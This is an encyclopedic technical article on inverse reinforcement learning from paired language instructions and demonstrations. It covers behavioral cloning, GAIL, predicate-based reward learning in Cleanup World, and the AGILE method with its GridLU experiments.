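# Inverse reinforcement learning from paired language instructions and demonstrations

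## Learning what an instruction asks for from examples of it being carried out

Inverse reinforcement learning from paired instructions and demonstrations is a way of teaching a machine, usually a robot or a simulated character, to carry out instructions given in words. Each training example pairs an instruction with behavior that fulfilled it. A learning algorithm uses these examples to build a function that scores how well behavior fulfills an instruction, and the machine then practices until its behavior scores well. The method is a form of imitation learning, which is machine learning from examples of expert behavior. It also draws on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

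In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward by hand, which is laborious when tasks are described in language. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, give the example instruction "build an L-like shape from red blocks". The L may stand anywhere and face any way, and stray blue blocks do not matter. A reward program has to account for all of this, and do the same for every other instruction the agent might receive, but it is much easier to collect pictures of finished Ls.

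### One instruction, two houses

*From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with an agent in a house, which is told to "go to the fruit bowl". Suppose a robot has to obey this command in two houses. In the first, the kitchen is through a door on the left of the hall. In the second, there is a wall on the left, and the kitchen is to the right, behind the living room. The moves that succeed in the first house would run the robot into the wall in the second, but the test for having arrived, whether the bowl is in front of the robot, is the same in both.

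The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which in this example includes where the robot is, which way it faces, and where the bowl is. A robot rarely has access to the full state. It has an *observation*, such as a camera image, and an image taken in the hall does not show the kitchen. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, notes that algorithms designed for states also run on observations, but with some loss of performance, which a memory of recent observations can partly recover. An *action* is one of the choices available to the agent. Fu and colleagues' simulated agent has four actions: step forward, turn left, turn right, and interact with an object.

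The *dynamics*, p(s′ | s, a), give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The two houses have different dynamics, because turning left and stepping forward moves the robot into the kitchen in one and leaves it where it was in the other. A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state.

A *reward*, r(s, a), is a number attached to taking action a in state s. The *return* is the total reward over a whole run, or trajectory, and later rewards usually count for less:

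G = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.99 and the robot receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the bowl and 0 at all other times, arriving at step 10 gives a return of 0.99¹⁰, about 0.90, and arriving at step 20 gives about 0.82. The shorter route has the higher return even though the reward contains no term for speed. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, by trial and error or, if a model of the dynamics is available, by calculation.

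The instruction is an additional input, c. The policy becomes π(a | s, c), and the reward becomes an *instruction-conditioned reward*, r(s, a, c). The reward for standing in front of the fruit bowl should be high when c is "go to the fruit bowl" and low when c is "go to the bed". Fu and colleagues also require the reward network to take the observation as input instead of the underlying state, which matters when the reward is used in new houses. Grid square (3, 7) may be a kitchen in one house and a bathroom in another, so a reward defined on coordinates is useless outside the house it came from, while one defined on what the camera shows might still work.

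Robotics research in 2026 uses the same form, extended over time. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) defines an embodied reward model as a map from a sequence of observations and a free-form instruction to a score for each moment. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that use large pretrained models for this kind of judgment, so that one evaluator can serve many tasks.

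### Copy the actions, or infer a reward

The data are pairs (c₁, τ₁), (c₂, τ₂) and so on, where each τ is a demonstration of the instruction c being carried out. Demonstrations vary greatly in how much they contain. When a person drives the robot by remote control, the recording holds every observation together with the action the person chose. At the other extreme, a demonstration is a single picture of the finished job, which is all that AGILE (Bahdanau et al., 2018) takes from its experts.

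*Behavioral cloning* uses the pairs as ordinary supervised training data. It cuts the demonstrations into M separate moments, each with an instruction, an observation and an action, and adjusts the policy's weights θ to minimize

−(1/M) Σ log π_θ(aⱼ | oⱼ, cⱼ).

The loss falls as the policy puts more probability on the demonstrator's actions. For continuous actions, such as the turning force on a joint, a common loss is the squared distance between the policy's action and the demonstrator's.

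Cloning requires recordings of actions that the learner can perform. Bahdanau and colleagues point out that methods which learn from complete demonstrations assume that the agent and the demonstrator have the same means of acting. A video of a person walking to a fruit bowl, for example, doesn't include the commands a wheeled robot would need to get there. Given suitable recordings, though, cloning requires no simulator or practice runs.

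Cloning's known weakness is that errors compound. Ho and Ermon (2016) explain in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that cloning fits decisions one time step at a time and tends to succeed only with large amounts of data. If a robot trained this way turns a little late in the hall, it ends up at an angle that no demonstration covers, so its next move is more likely to be wrong too.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is a less direct approach. Ng and Russell framed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. Getting an agent that acts requires a second stage, in which reinforcement learning trains a policy on the inferred reward. Ho and Ermon argue that compounding single-step errors are not an issue, because the reward ranks whole trajectories. The demonstrations also don't need to include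 recorded actions if the reward depends only on states.

Learning a reward instead of a policy means the agent needs access to the environment. A bowl detector can confirm that the agent has reached the bowl but doesn't show how to get there, so the agent must either try things out or plan with a model of the house. Many IRL algorithms also need reinforcement learning to fit the reward itself. They adjust the reward, work out the best behavior under it, compare that behavior with the demonstrations, and repeat. Ho and Ermon say that many of these algorithms take an extreme amount of computation to run. Fu and colleagues favor learning rewards, but say a policy is better when time or safety rules out training in the new environment, as it would for a delivery robot that enters a stranger's house only once.

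Current practice often combines imitation learning with a reward model. As Tian and colleagues describe it, a robot's policy first learns by imitation from a large dataset. The reward model can then supply the signal for further reinforcement learning or help choose actions at run time. In the second case, the policy is frozen and proposes several actions, and the system executes the one whose predicted outcome scores highest.

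### Why successes alone do not determine a reward

Suppose the reward is a network D(c, s) that outputs the probability that state s fulfills instruction c. The N training examples are all successes, so the natural loss is

−(1/N) Σ log D(cᵢ, sᵢ).

The loss cannot go below zero, and a network that outputs 1 for every input reaches zero exactly. This network is useless as a reward function. It ignores the instruction and gives the robot a reward of 1 whether the robot is at the bowl, in the hall or has its camera against the wall. All runs of equal length therefore have the same return, which leaves reinforcement learning nothing to improve.

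IRL has had a form of this problem from the beginning. Every policy is optimal for a reward of zero everywhere, so, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, the zero reward is always a possible solution. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no single experiment can establish that an agent's reward is not constant. An agent indifferent to all outcomes may do anything, including drive straight to the fruit bowl.

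Without help, even a sensible algorithm may give this silly answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) treats the search for a reward as a linear program, an optimization under linear constraints, and finds that the constraints from the demonstrations do not exclude a constant reward. A solver may return one, depending on how it breaks ties. The paper offers two remedies. The first penalizes rewards under which actions absent from the demonstrations look optimal. The second adds a baseline policy that is known or assumed to be much worse than the demonstrators, and selects the reward that gives the widest gap in return between them. Both remedies use something other than the successful demonstrations as an example of failure.

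Most methods in this field can be told apart by what they use as negative examples. Maximum-entropy IRL uses all the other trajectories the agent could have taken, since their probabilities and the demonstration's must sum to one. AGILE uses the agent's own attempts. Other methods pair a successful recording with the wrong instruction or cut it off before the end.

The choice of negative examples matters because a network learns only the distinctions it needs to tell its examples apart. If every negative example for "go to the fruit bowl" shows the robot halfway down a hall, the network can separate successes from failures by checking whether the robot has stopped beside some furniture. It will then also accept a robot parked at the bed. To prevent this, the data need to include the bed scene paired with the fruit-bowl instruction and marked as a failure. Liang and colleagues state the general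 rule that a network that judges success can reject only the kinds of failed ending that its negative examples cover. Rejecting a wrong object or destination therefore requires negative examples with that kind of error, or some other grounding in the instruction.

*RoboReward* (2026) shows the effect at scale. Its reward models grade robot videos from 1 to 5. One model was trained on scored robot runs from RoboArena, a public evaluation project, and a large set of demonstrations that were all successful. It did well on further RoboArena runs but failed to generalize to the rest of the test set. Adding negative examples, made by changing the instructions or clipping the videos of successful demonstrations, substantially improved overall accuracy. Leaving out only the clipped videos raised the average error from 0.845 to 1.075 grade points.

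Robot datasets contain few failures because failures are slow and sometimes dangerous to collect. Tian and colleagues add that the field has mostly trained robots by imitation, for which failed attempts contaminate the data. Curators therefore filter them out, which leaves datasets assembled for cloning without the failures a reward learner needs.

*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is a partial exception to the need for negatives. It trains on successful demonstrations alone, with no failure labels or synthetic failures. Its model predicts how a compressed representation of the scene should change next if the task is going well, and the reward measures how closely the actual change matches the prediction in direction and size. A constant output does not fit the demonstrations, because the right prediction differs from moment to moment. Departure from the prediction takes the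 place of negative examples. The argument above therefore applies to a scoring function that can take any value anywhere, and restricting the form of the score is an alternative to supplying negatives.

The practice of using the learner's own behavior as the contrast comes from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced for single tasks without language. GAIL trains two networks in alternation. The policy acts in the environment, and a *discriminator* learns to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the expert's. The discriminator's output serves as the reward for the next policy update, which moves the policy toward behavior the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The discriminator then trains on the new behavior. (In Ho and Ermon's notation, a high output marks the learner, and the policy minimizes it; later work on instructions mostly reverses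 this.) They tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, making a humanoid walk, GAIL matched the expert with every dataset size they tried, while cloning never exceeded 60 percent of expert performance. On Reacher, a simpler task, cloning made better use of few demonstrations. Although GAIL could learn from few demonstrations, it needed about as much interaction with the environment as training the expert from the true reward had taken.

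### What should carry over to the second house

Ho and Ermon also asked why IRL should spend computation on learning a reward, which does not directly specify how to act, if the aim is to have an agent act like the expert. This is a good question for one task in one environment. Their answer was GAIL, which learns the policy directly and uses the discriminator only to train it.

Keeping the learned reward should help a robot follow instructions in unfamiliar houses. Ng and Russell held that the reward, rather than the policy, is the most transferable definition of a task. Bahdanau and colleagues apply this idea to language, saying that knowledge of how instructions define goals should generalize more strongly than knowledge of the behavior needed to reach them. Fu and colleagues argue that a policy mapping words directly to actions has to both interpret the command and plan a route, so the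 robot fails if either ability doesn't generalize to a new house. With a learned reward, only the interpretation has to generalize, because the robot can plan a new route once it is there.

The hypothesis is plausible, but comparing the two methods' performance does not settle it. The reward learner can practice or plan in the second house, while the cloned policy must act there without doing either. If the reward learner does better, the extra practice or planning may explain the result as much as any difference in how well meanings and plans generalize. The learned reward function must also recognize the bowl in a room it has never processed and depend on the right feature of the scene. If it depends only on whether a bowl is in view, it will reward a robot for standing at the far end of the kitchen.

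What an instruction asks for cannot always be separated from how it should be done. Fu and colleagues left out commands such as "turn left, walk down the hallway" because these specify the actions and leave nothing to plan. Tian and colleagues tested reward models on an instruction to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. A picture of the lid on the table cannot show whether the robot hit the bowl on the way, so a reward based only on the final state will miss part of the instruction.

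## 2012–2018: Rewards built from hand-written predicates

The first systems to learn from instructions paired with demonstrations received the position and properties of every object from their programmers, so they did not have to find objects such as a fruit bowl in a camera image. Programmers also supplied a set of *predicates*, functions that return true or false about those objects. A reward could then be a short logical expression, and learning an instruction meant finding the right expression.

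Much of this work used Cleanup World, a simulated grid of colored rooms joined by doorways, where an agent pushes toys. *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Instructions* (Babeş-Vroman, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2012) describes it with four classes of object (agent, room, doorway and toy) and predicates such as isStar(toy), isGreen(room) and toyIn(toy, room). This kind of description is called an object-oriented Markov decision process. The reward for putting toy t1 in room r1 is 1 if toyIn(t1, r1) is true and −1 otherwise.

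That reward means nothing in a house with different toys and rooms, so the paper replaces the named objects with variables. The resulting *lifted* reward pays 1 when

there exist a toy t and a room r such that P₁(t), P₂(r) and toyIn(t, r) are all true.

If P₁ is isStar and P₂ is isGreen, this is a reward for taking a star to a green room, in any layout with toys and rooms.

### The three-module design of 2012

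The 2012 design divides the work among a semantic parser, an IRL module and a task-abstraction module. The paper follows one training example, "Push the star into the green room", through all three.

The parser starts with a grammar but no link between words and predicates. It produces two candidate readings of the sentence: in one, "push" relates the star to the room, and in the other, "push" applies only to the star and "into" relates the star to the room. The task-abstraction module uses these readings to determine the number and kinds of objects involved. It then gives the IRL module a list of features to weigh: the agent touching the toy, the toy being in room r1, the toy being in room r2, and the agent being in r1.

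The sentence narrows the IRL module's search for a reward. The module builds on a method from Babes, Marivate and Subramanian (2011), *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*. The method calculates how probable the demonstration would be for an agent pursuing a given reward, then adjusts the reward's weights by gradient ascent to make the demonstration more probable. In the example, the toy being in r1 gets a weight of 1.91, touching the toy 1.12, and the agent being in r1 0.80. The task-abstraction module keeps the features with the highest weights and stores a reusable task, blockToRoom. It also sends the parser new probabilities for the two readings, so the inferred reward helps settle what the sentence means.

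This was a plan, and the team had not finished building it. Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still described the full system as under construction two years later. What the team tested was a simplified version called Model 0, which treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words. For a sentence S and demonstration T, it scores each candidate reward R by

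Pr(R | S, T) ∝ Pr(R) · Pr(T | R) · ∏ Pr(w | R),

where the product runs over the words w in S. The term Pr(T | R) measures how well the reward explains the behavior. To calculate it, the model assumes that the demonstrator chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. Training alternates between estimating which reward belongs to each pair and re-estimating the word probabilities, a procedure known as expectation-maximization (EM).

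The training set had six sentences, three about taking the star to the green room and three about going there. Model 0 gave the new instruction "Go to green room" a probability of 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ under the going reward and 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ under the star reward, so the agent went to the room as asked. "Go with the star to green" also scored higher under the going reward (2.10 × 10⁻⁵ against 8.25 × 10⁻⁷), so the agent left the star behind. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues attribute this error to the weight the model puts on the frequency of words such as "go". Vroman reports that the experiment used hand-picked, simplified sentences, and that about a third of the instructions collected from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were badly malformed.

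### From a demonstration to the meaning of "red"

MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2014), in *Translating English to Reward Functions*, developed a model of tasks that can work with different language models. A companion paper by MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues, *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment*, explains the version that uses IBM Model 2, a statistical method for translating between languages. The model describes how an instruction and a demonstration could arise together:

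1. Pick a lifted task from a designer's list, such as taking an object to a room or going to a room.
2. Assign objects in the scene to the task's variables.
3. Pick some facts that are true of those objects, such as isYellow(o) and isRed(r).
4. Write the task and facts as a string, "blockInRoom block room isYellow block isRed room", and translate it into English.
5. Act by the optimal policy for the task.

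The training data contain only the English sentence and the behavior, so the learner has to infer the rest.

For example, the instruction might be "take the yellow chair to the red room", in a house with two chairs (yellow and blue) and three rooms (red, green and blue). If the designer's list contains only the two tasks in step 1, there are six ways to take a chair to a room and three ways to go to a room. The model gives the two lifted tasks equal probability, then divides each one's probability equally among its assignments. Each chair-moving task therefore starts with a probability of 1/12, and each going task with 1/6.

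In the demonstration, the robot walks around behind the yellow chair and pushes it into the red room. A robot whose only task was to reach the red room would rarely make that detour. Suppose that, allowing for some mistakes, the demonstration is 20 times as probable under "yellow chair to red room" as under "go to the red room", and that its probability under the other seven tasks is negligible. The odds are then 20 × 1/12 to 1 × 1/6, or ten to one, so the chair-moving task has a probability of about 0.91.

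The trace does not show which facts the speaker had in mind, because the object is both yellow and a chair. The learner therefore pairs the sentence with every candidate string and adds each pair to its training set, weighted by the string's probability. About 0.91 of the weight for the word "take" goes to strings that begin with blockInRoom, and 0.09 to strings that begin with agentInRoom.

EM then divides the credit among the symbols within each string. In a smaller example, the phrase "red room" is paired with the symbols isRed and room, and "green room" with isGreen and room. EM first splits each word evenly between its two symbols. The symbol room occurs with the word "room" twice and with "red" only once, so after one round it produces "red" with probability 1/4, while isRed produces "red" with probability 1/2. The next round credits two-thirds of "red" to isRed, which raises isRed's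 probability of producing "red" from 0.50 to 0.57. Further rounds push it toward 1.

IBM Model 2 also learns which positions in the string tend to match which positions in the sentence. Without this, it could not distinguish a yellow chair going to a red room from a red chair going to a yellow room, because the two strings contain the same symbols.

For a new instruction e in a new starting state s, the probability of a particular task t is

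Pr(t | e, s) ∝ Σ_l Pr(l | s) Pr(t | s, l) Σ_c Pr(c | s, l, t) Pr(e | l, c),

where l is a lifted task and c a set of facts. A standard planner then works out how to carry out the most probable task.

This method learns from successes alone and avoids the constant reward described earlier, because the designer's list contains no such reward. It compares how well each task on the list explains a demonstration, so each task is judged against the others. However, the agent cannot learn a task that the designer left off the list.

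The companion paper's own experiment replaced demonstrations with a trainer's rewards and punishments, because driving a robot by remote control can be slow and takes skill. One of the authors gave the agent seven instructions, four about going to colored rooms and then three about moving an object. The agent interpreted the last three correctly without correction, although the objects were new to it. The task was made easier by having only one object to move in each scene.

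### New rooms and a different robot

In *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015) trained a model on demonstrations. The model transferred to new environments and to a robot whose actions differed from those used in training.

In the project's code repository, *commandsToTasks*, MacGlashan (as jmacglashan) tells users to expect about 85% accuracy on the Mechanical Turk dataset. The model is tested on the instructions it was trained on, so the figure measures how well it fits its training data, not how well it handles new sentences.

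Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues (2017), in *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities*, explain why lifted rewards carry over to new layouts. If the blue room is always room1 in training, a model may learn to translate "blue room" as room1. The robot then goes to the wrong room when the blue and green rooms trade places. If the model instead translates the phrase as roomIsBlue, the room is identified by its color in the new layout, and the robot goes to the right one.

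Similarly, a second robot can use the same reward and plan with its own actions, because the reward refers to objects and rooms but not to motor commands.

Neither test required the learned model to recognize anything, because a programmer had written predicates that gave the right answer in every new room.

### Learning from the state before and the state after

Arumugam and colleagues trained neural networks on instructions already labelled with the correct reward function. Such labels take expert work, and a network that picks from a fixed set of rewards cannot build a new one. In 2018, Williams, Gopalan and colleagues, in *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision*, removed the need for labels. (They say that the 2015 system needed them too, but MacGlashan and colleagues describe learning from demonstrations, and their code treats the task as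 hidden.)

Their parser builds a reward out of the meanings of individual words. "Go by the red chair" becomes an expression that is true when the agent is near the object that is both red and a chair. The parser can also handle "the biggest room" and "the room that the block is in". The training data give only the state of the world before and after each task. For each sentence the parser proposes many expressions, and an expression y passes if

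y is false in the state before and true in the state after,

for every pair of states supplied with the sentence. Training then adjusts the parser to favor expressions that pass.

The state before the task thus serves as a negative example, which rules out expressions that are always true but little else. If the instruction is "go near the block" and the agent enters the blue room and stops beside the block, the expression "the agent is in the blue room" also fits. Williams, Rhee and colleagues (2017), in a workshop paper of the same title, had already found that their parser often confused being near an object with being in a room.

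To fix this, Williams and colleagues showed each task in several layouts. Mechanical Turk workers saw three pairs of before-and-after pictures and wrote one instruction to fit them all. They wrote 2,211 instructions for 23 tasks, and the researchers removed 174 of them as wrong or misleading. On held-out instructions, the parser reached an F1 score of 0.82 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). The score fell to 0.75 with two pairs per instruction and 0.71 with one. It was 0.64 when the training and test data included the bad instructions.

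Checking two states is also far faster than planning a route for every proposed expression. On 50 training instructions, the method took 87 seconds, while a baseline that planned up to 10 steps ahead took 6.67 hours. The method's F1 score was 0.72 and the baseline's was 0.667, but with only 20 test instructions, that difference is too small to show which is more accurate.

In a final test, Williams and colleagues trained the parser on six sentences about going to the green room or moving next to the block. A real robot then obeyed "go to the blue room", which was not one of the six. The parser's initial dictionary already linked "blue" to the predicate for blue, so the parser only had to learn how to combine that word with the rest of the sentence.

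### Planning in any layout, with predicates written by hand

A planner given a reward over predicates can handle any layout that the predicates describe, and its policy can cope with a slip or a locked door that would make a fixed sequence of moves fail. But planning can be slow. Arumugam and colleagues report that baseline planners took more than 20 seconds on half of their tasks, while their own system responded within one second on 90 percent by breaking tasks into subtasks.

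The larger drawback is that a person has to write every predicate, and the system needs a source for the facts that the predicates check. In Williams and colleagues' robot test, a motion-capture rig tracked the robot and the block. Anything the predicates leave out is also missing from the reward. When a user told the robot to "get to the right of the block", the researchers expected it to drive around. The planner moved the block instead, because that was more efficient and nothing in the reward required the block to stay put. This scheme also cannot translate instructions about the route, such as "walk carefully along the river".

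Work in 2018 and 2019 turned to learning rewards from images, which removes the need to write a predicate for each property. The symbolic approach has continued, with less written by hand. For example, *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen et al., 2025) trains agents from structured task descriptions without manually designed reward functions or massive datasets.

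## 2018: AGILE trains a reward model against the agent's own attempts

AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples) replaces hand-written predicates with a neural network that evaluates images of the world. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Learning to Follow Language Instructions with Adversarial Reward Induction*, which they later retitled *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*.

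The training data are pairs (c, g), where c is an instruction and g is a goal state, an image of the world after an expert has carried out c. The pairs don't include the expert's actions or the intermediate states. AGILE also needs practice problems, each consisting of an instruction and a starting state, and a simulator in which the agent can attempt them. After training, the agent receives the instruction but no image of the goal.

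### The two objectives

The discriminator D(c, s) outputs the probability that state s fulfills instruction c. Its positive examples are the expert's pairs. Its negative examples come from the replay buffer, which stores the states the agent has recently visited, each with the instruction the agent was attempting. Training minimizes a cross-entropy loss,

L = E_expert[−log D(c, g)] + E_buffer[−log(1 − D(c, s))],

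where E_expert and E_buffer are averages over the two sources.

A network that always outputs 1 would still make the first term zero, but it would make the second term infinite. The best constant output is now 0.5, and a network can improve on it only by distinguishing expert data from the buffer. If a pair makes up a fraction p of the expert data and a fraction q of the buffer, the output that minimizes the loss for that pair is p/(p + q). A pair that is four times as common in the expert data as in the buffer should therefore score 0.8.

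The policy is a second network with its own weights. It maximizes

R = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · 1{D(c, sₜ) > 0.5} ] + α H(π),

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its actions are, and the small weight α (0.01 in the experiments) encourages exploration.

The agent earns a reward at every step it spends in an accepted state, so its return is highest if it finishes early and then leaves the result alone. In a 30-step episode with γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches an accepted state at step 10 and stays there has a return of about 17.4, compared with about 8.6 if it arrives at step 20.

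### One training cycle

Suppose the instruction is "put a red circle above a blue square".

1. The simulator supplies the instruction and a starting state.
2. The policy acts for 15 steps, which is half an episode. The states it visits go into the replay buffer with the instruction. The buffer holds 100,000 pairs, and old pairs drop out when it is full.
3. The discriminator scores the same states. Each state that scores above 0.5 earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
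4. A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts the policy's weights so that actions become more probable if they led to a higher return than expected.
5. The discriminator takes one gradient step on 128 expert pairs and 128 pairs from the buffer.

In practice these steps run in parallel, with 15 processes training the policy and one training the discriminator. Some states in the buffer may already fulfill the instruction, so AGILE discards the highest-scoring ones before using the rest as negative examples. Bahdanau and colleagues found it crucial to limit the size of the discriminator's weights.

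The policy and the discriminator are separate networks, so an engineer can freeze the discriminator and train the policy further on its output. Bahdanau and colleagues did this after making some blocks immovable.

### Three changes to GAIL

AGILE takes its alternating updates from GAIL, but both of its networks receive the instruction as input. One agent can therefore learn hundreds of tasks, whereas Ho and Ermon trained a separate policy for each task.

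AGILE's discriminator also evaluates states alone, while GAIL's evaluates states and actions together. Some later work includes actions again. *CounterAlign* (2026) trains a discriminator for robot policies that takes an image, an instruction and a short sequence of actions. The expert's actions serve as positive examples, and the policy's own proposals for the same situations serve as negatives. Training needs no further interaction with the environment.

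The last change is that the reward is either 0 or 1. Bahdanau and colleagues first defended this choice by comparing it with log D(c, s), which they took to be the GAIL-style reward. Log D(c, s) falls without limit as D approaches 0, so two states can receive very different rewards even though neither fulfills the instruction.

They later corrected the comparison. GAIL's log D is a cost to minimize, and its discriminator's outputs run the opposite way from AGILE's. Translating GAIL's objective into AGILE's notation therefore means replacing D with 1 − D and reversing the sign, which gives a reward of −log(1 − D(c, s)). The difference is large for states that the discriminator rejects:

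| D(c, s) | AGILE's reward | log D | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | −6.91 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −2.30 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −0.11 | 2.30 |

The two rejected states differ by 4.6 under log D, more than the gap between the better one and the accepted state. They are almost equal under −log(1 − D), so the original objection no longer applies.

Bahdanau and colleagues had not tried the corrected reward but expected it to work. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, including Bahdanau, used it in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) to train an agent to follow instructions in another grid world. Their plain version failed on every grid-world level they tested, which they attributed to false negatives rather than the form of the reward.

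*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out a different drawback of −log(1 − D). This reward is never negative, so if reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent may collect more reward by putting it off. The reward therefore suits tasks in which the agent should survive as long as possible, but not tasks it should finish quickly. AGILE's reward is never negative either, but its episodes have a fixed length, so the agent gains nothing by delaying.

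The threshold seems to matter little. Bahdanau and colleagues got similar but slightly worse results with other thresholds and when they used D directly as the reward.

### The GridLU world and the networks

Bahdanau and colleagues tested AGILE in GridLU, a 5×5 grid surrounded by walls. The name alludes to SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's early program for following commands about blocks. The blocks in GridLU are circles, triangles and squares in red, blue or green. The agent moves around the grid like a cursor and can pick up a block and drop it elsewhere, but it cannot enter an occupied cell while carrying one.

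Both networks receive a 56-by-56-pixel color image of the whole grid. The agent changes color when it is carrying something, so the image shows the complete state.

The instructions are formulas, not English sentences. "Put a red circle above a blue square" becomes

NorthFrom(Color('red', Shape('circle', SCENE)), Color('blue', Shape('square', SCENE))).

In most experiments, both the policy and the discriminator were neural module networks, which use the formula as a wiring diagram. There are 12 modules: three for shapes, three for colors, five for spatial relations and one for the agent. For the formula above, the "circle" module processes features of the image and passes its output to "red". The "square" module does the same with "blue", and "NorthFrom" combines the two results. A module for the word w calculates

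ReLU((1 + a_w) · (W ∗ h) + b_w),

where h is the module's input and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The filter W, which the network slides across the image features, is the same for all modules. Each word has its own vectors a_w and b_w, which scale and shift the filtered features. This technique is called feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM. The last layers turn the output into a probability for the discriminator, or into a choice of action for the policy.

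This design still relies on some structure that people supplied. The network has to learn what "red" looks like, but the brackets in the formula already show that "red" describes the circle. A second design does without this structure. An LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one item at a time, reads the instruction as a plain string of symbols. Its final state sets the scaling and shifting in each layer of an ordinary five-layer image network.

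### Putting blocks next to each other

The first task, GridLU-Relations, has 990 instructions. In 150 of them, the agent has to move to a position relative to a block, and in the other 840 it has to place one block relative to another. Each grid also contains an extra block as a distraction. "Above" means in the cell directly above, which AGILE had to infer from the goal states.

A short program can check these relations, so Bahdanau and colleagues could compare AGILE with agents trained on the true reward. AGILE, which had to learn its reward from examples, ended 99.5 percent of its episodes in a correct state. Plain A3C with the true reward did worse. Adding reward prediction, an extra training task in which the network predicts from recent states whether a reward is coming, raised A3C to 99.9 percent, the best result. With the LSTM design, AGILE still succeeded in 97.5 percent of episodes,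 so it did not need to be given the instruction's structure.

In another test, the researchers held out 10 percent of the instructions during training. AGILE performed as well on these as on the rest, so it had not simply memorized a goal for each instruction. The test covers new combinations of familiar words, since all 990 instructions draw on the same small vocabulary.

AGILE needed many examples to do this well. Its success rate passed 50 percent with 8,000 goal states (about eight per instruction), but its best result took about 130,000 (roughly 130 per instruction). A program generated these images, so they took almost no human effort. If people had to build or label them, writing the reward by hand would be much less work for a task this simple.

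### Early mistakes as a curriculum

Plain A3C had more difficulty learning GridLU-Relations from the true reward than AGILE did from a learned one, which is surprising because the learned reward contains errors. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that some of these errors help.

The true reward is zero until the agent has placed everything correctly, which an untrained agent rarely does by chance. Early in training, AGILE's discriminator also rewards some incorrect states. Its false-positive rate was between 20 and 50 percent during the first 20 million steps, depending on how many high-scoring states the researchers discarded from the negative examples. Its false-negative rate stayed below 3 percent.

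An early discriminator might, for example, accept any grid with a red circle near a blue square. The agent would then learn to carry the circle toward the square, and its near misses would fill the replay buffer as negative examples. As the discriminator learned to reject them, the agent would have to place the circle more precisely to keep earning rewards, so the task would become harder over the course of training.

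The explanation fits the results, but the false positives and the fast learning occurred together, so the results do not show that one caused the other. One could test this by training a new policy from scratch on a finished discriminator, which makes far fewer of these mistakes. If the early mistakes help, the new policy should learn more slowly.

Other experiments have found that false positives seriously harm learning. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019), Lin, Baweja and Held trained a robot arm to reach target positions while flipping some of its rewards at random. The arm learned the task even with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance fell sharply as the rate of false positives rose.

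In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion for instruction-following agents in three game-like environments. The agents' rewards came from vision-language models, which measure how well images or video match a text. Such a model may give a high score for "pick up a tool, then fix a machine" when the agent has only picked up the tool. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, agents exploited this weakness by repeating easy actions that earned rewards, such as moving in a certain direction.

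These findings do not rule out a curriculum in AGILE, where false positives can fade during training. When the discriminator wrongly accepts a state, that state goes into the replay buffer as a negative example, and later updates lower its score. Rewarding the agent for picking up the tool could be a useful first step if the reward disappeared once the agent had learned to do it. The false positives in the two experiments had no comparable way to fade, because Lin and colleagues flipped rewards with a fixed probability, and Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their reward models on expert trajectories instead of the agent's attempts.

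### Building shapes without a programmed reward

The second task, GridLU-Arrangements, is closer to AGILE's intended use. The agent has to arrange four blocks into one of nine forms, such as a line, a square or a circle, anywhere in the grid and in any orientation. An instruction can name the form alone or add one of three colors, which makes 36 instructions. Bahdanau and colleagues could have written a reward function for this task but chose not to, and they judged the results by eye.

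Half the episodes began with four blocks of the same color. The other half began with eight blocks, four in each of two colors, and the instruction specified which color to use. Training used 100,000 goal states, under 0.03 percent of the roughly 390 million correct ones. The researchers ran the training ten times and kept the agent that was best at getting the discriminator to accept its behavior.

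In 200 test episodes, this agent built the correct shape 58 percent of the time. It succeeded in 92 percent of episodes with four blocks but only 24 percent of those with eight. Eight blocks fill about a third of the grid, and the agent cannot carry a block through an occupied cell. In these crowded grids, it tended to work toward the right shape, but blocks of the other color got in its way and it could not recover.

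This suggests that the policy was the weak part and that the discriminator had learned the shapes. But the success rate alone cannot establish this, because more discriminator errors in crowded grids could also lower it, and this task had no programmed reward to check the discriminator's output against.
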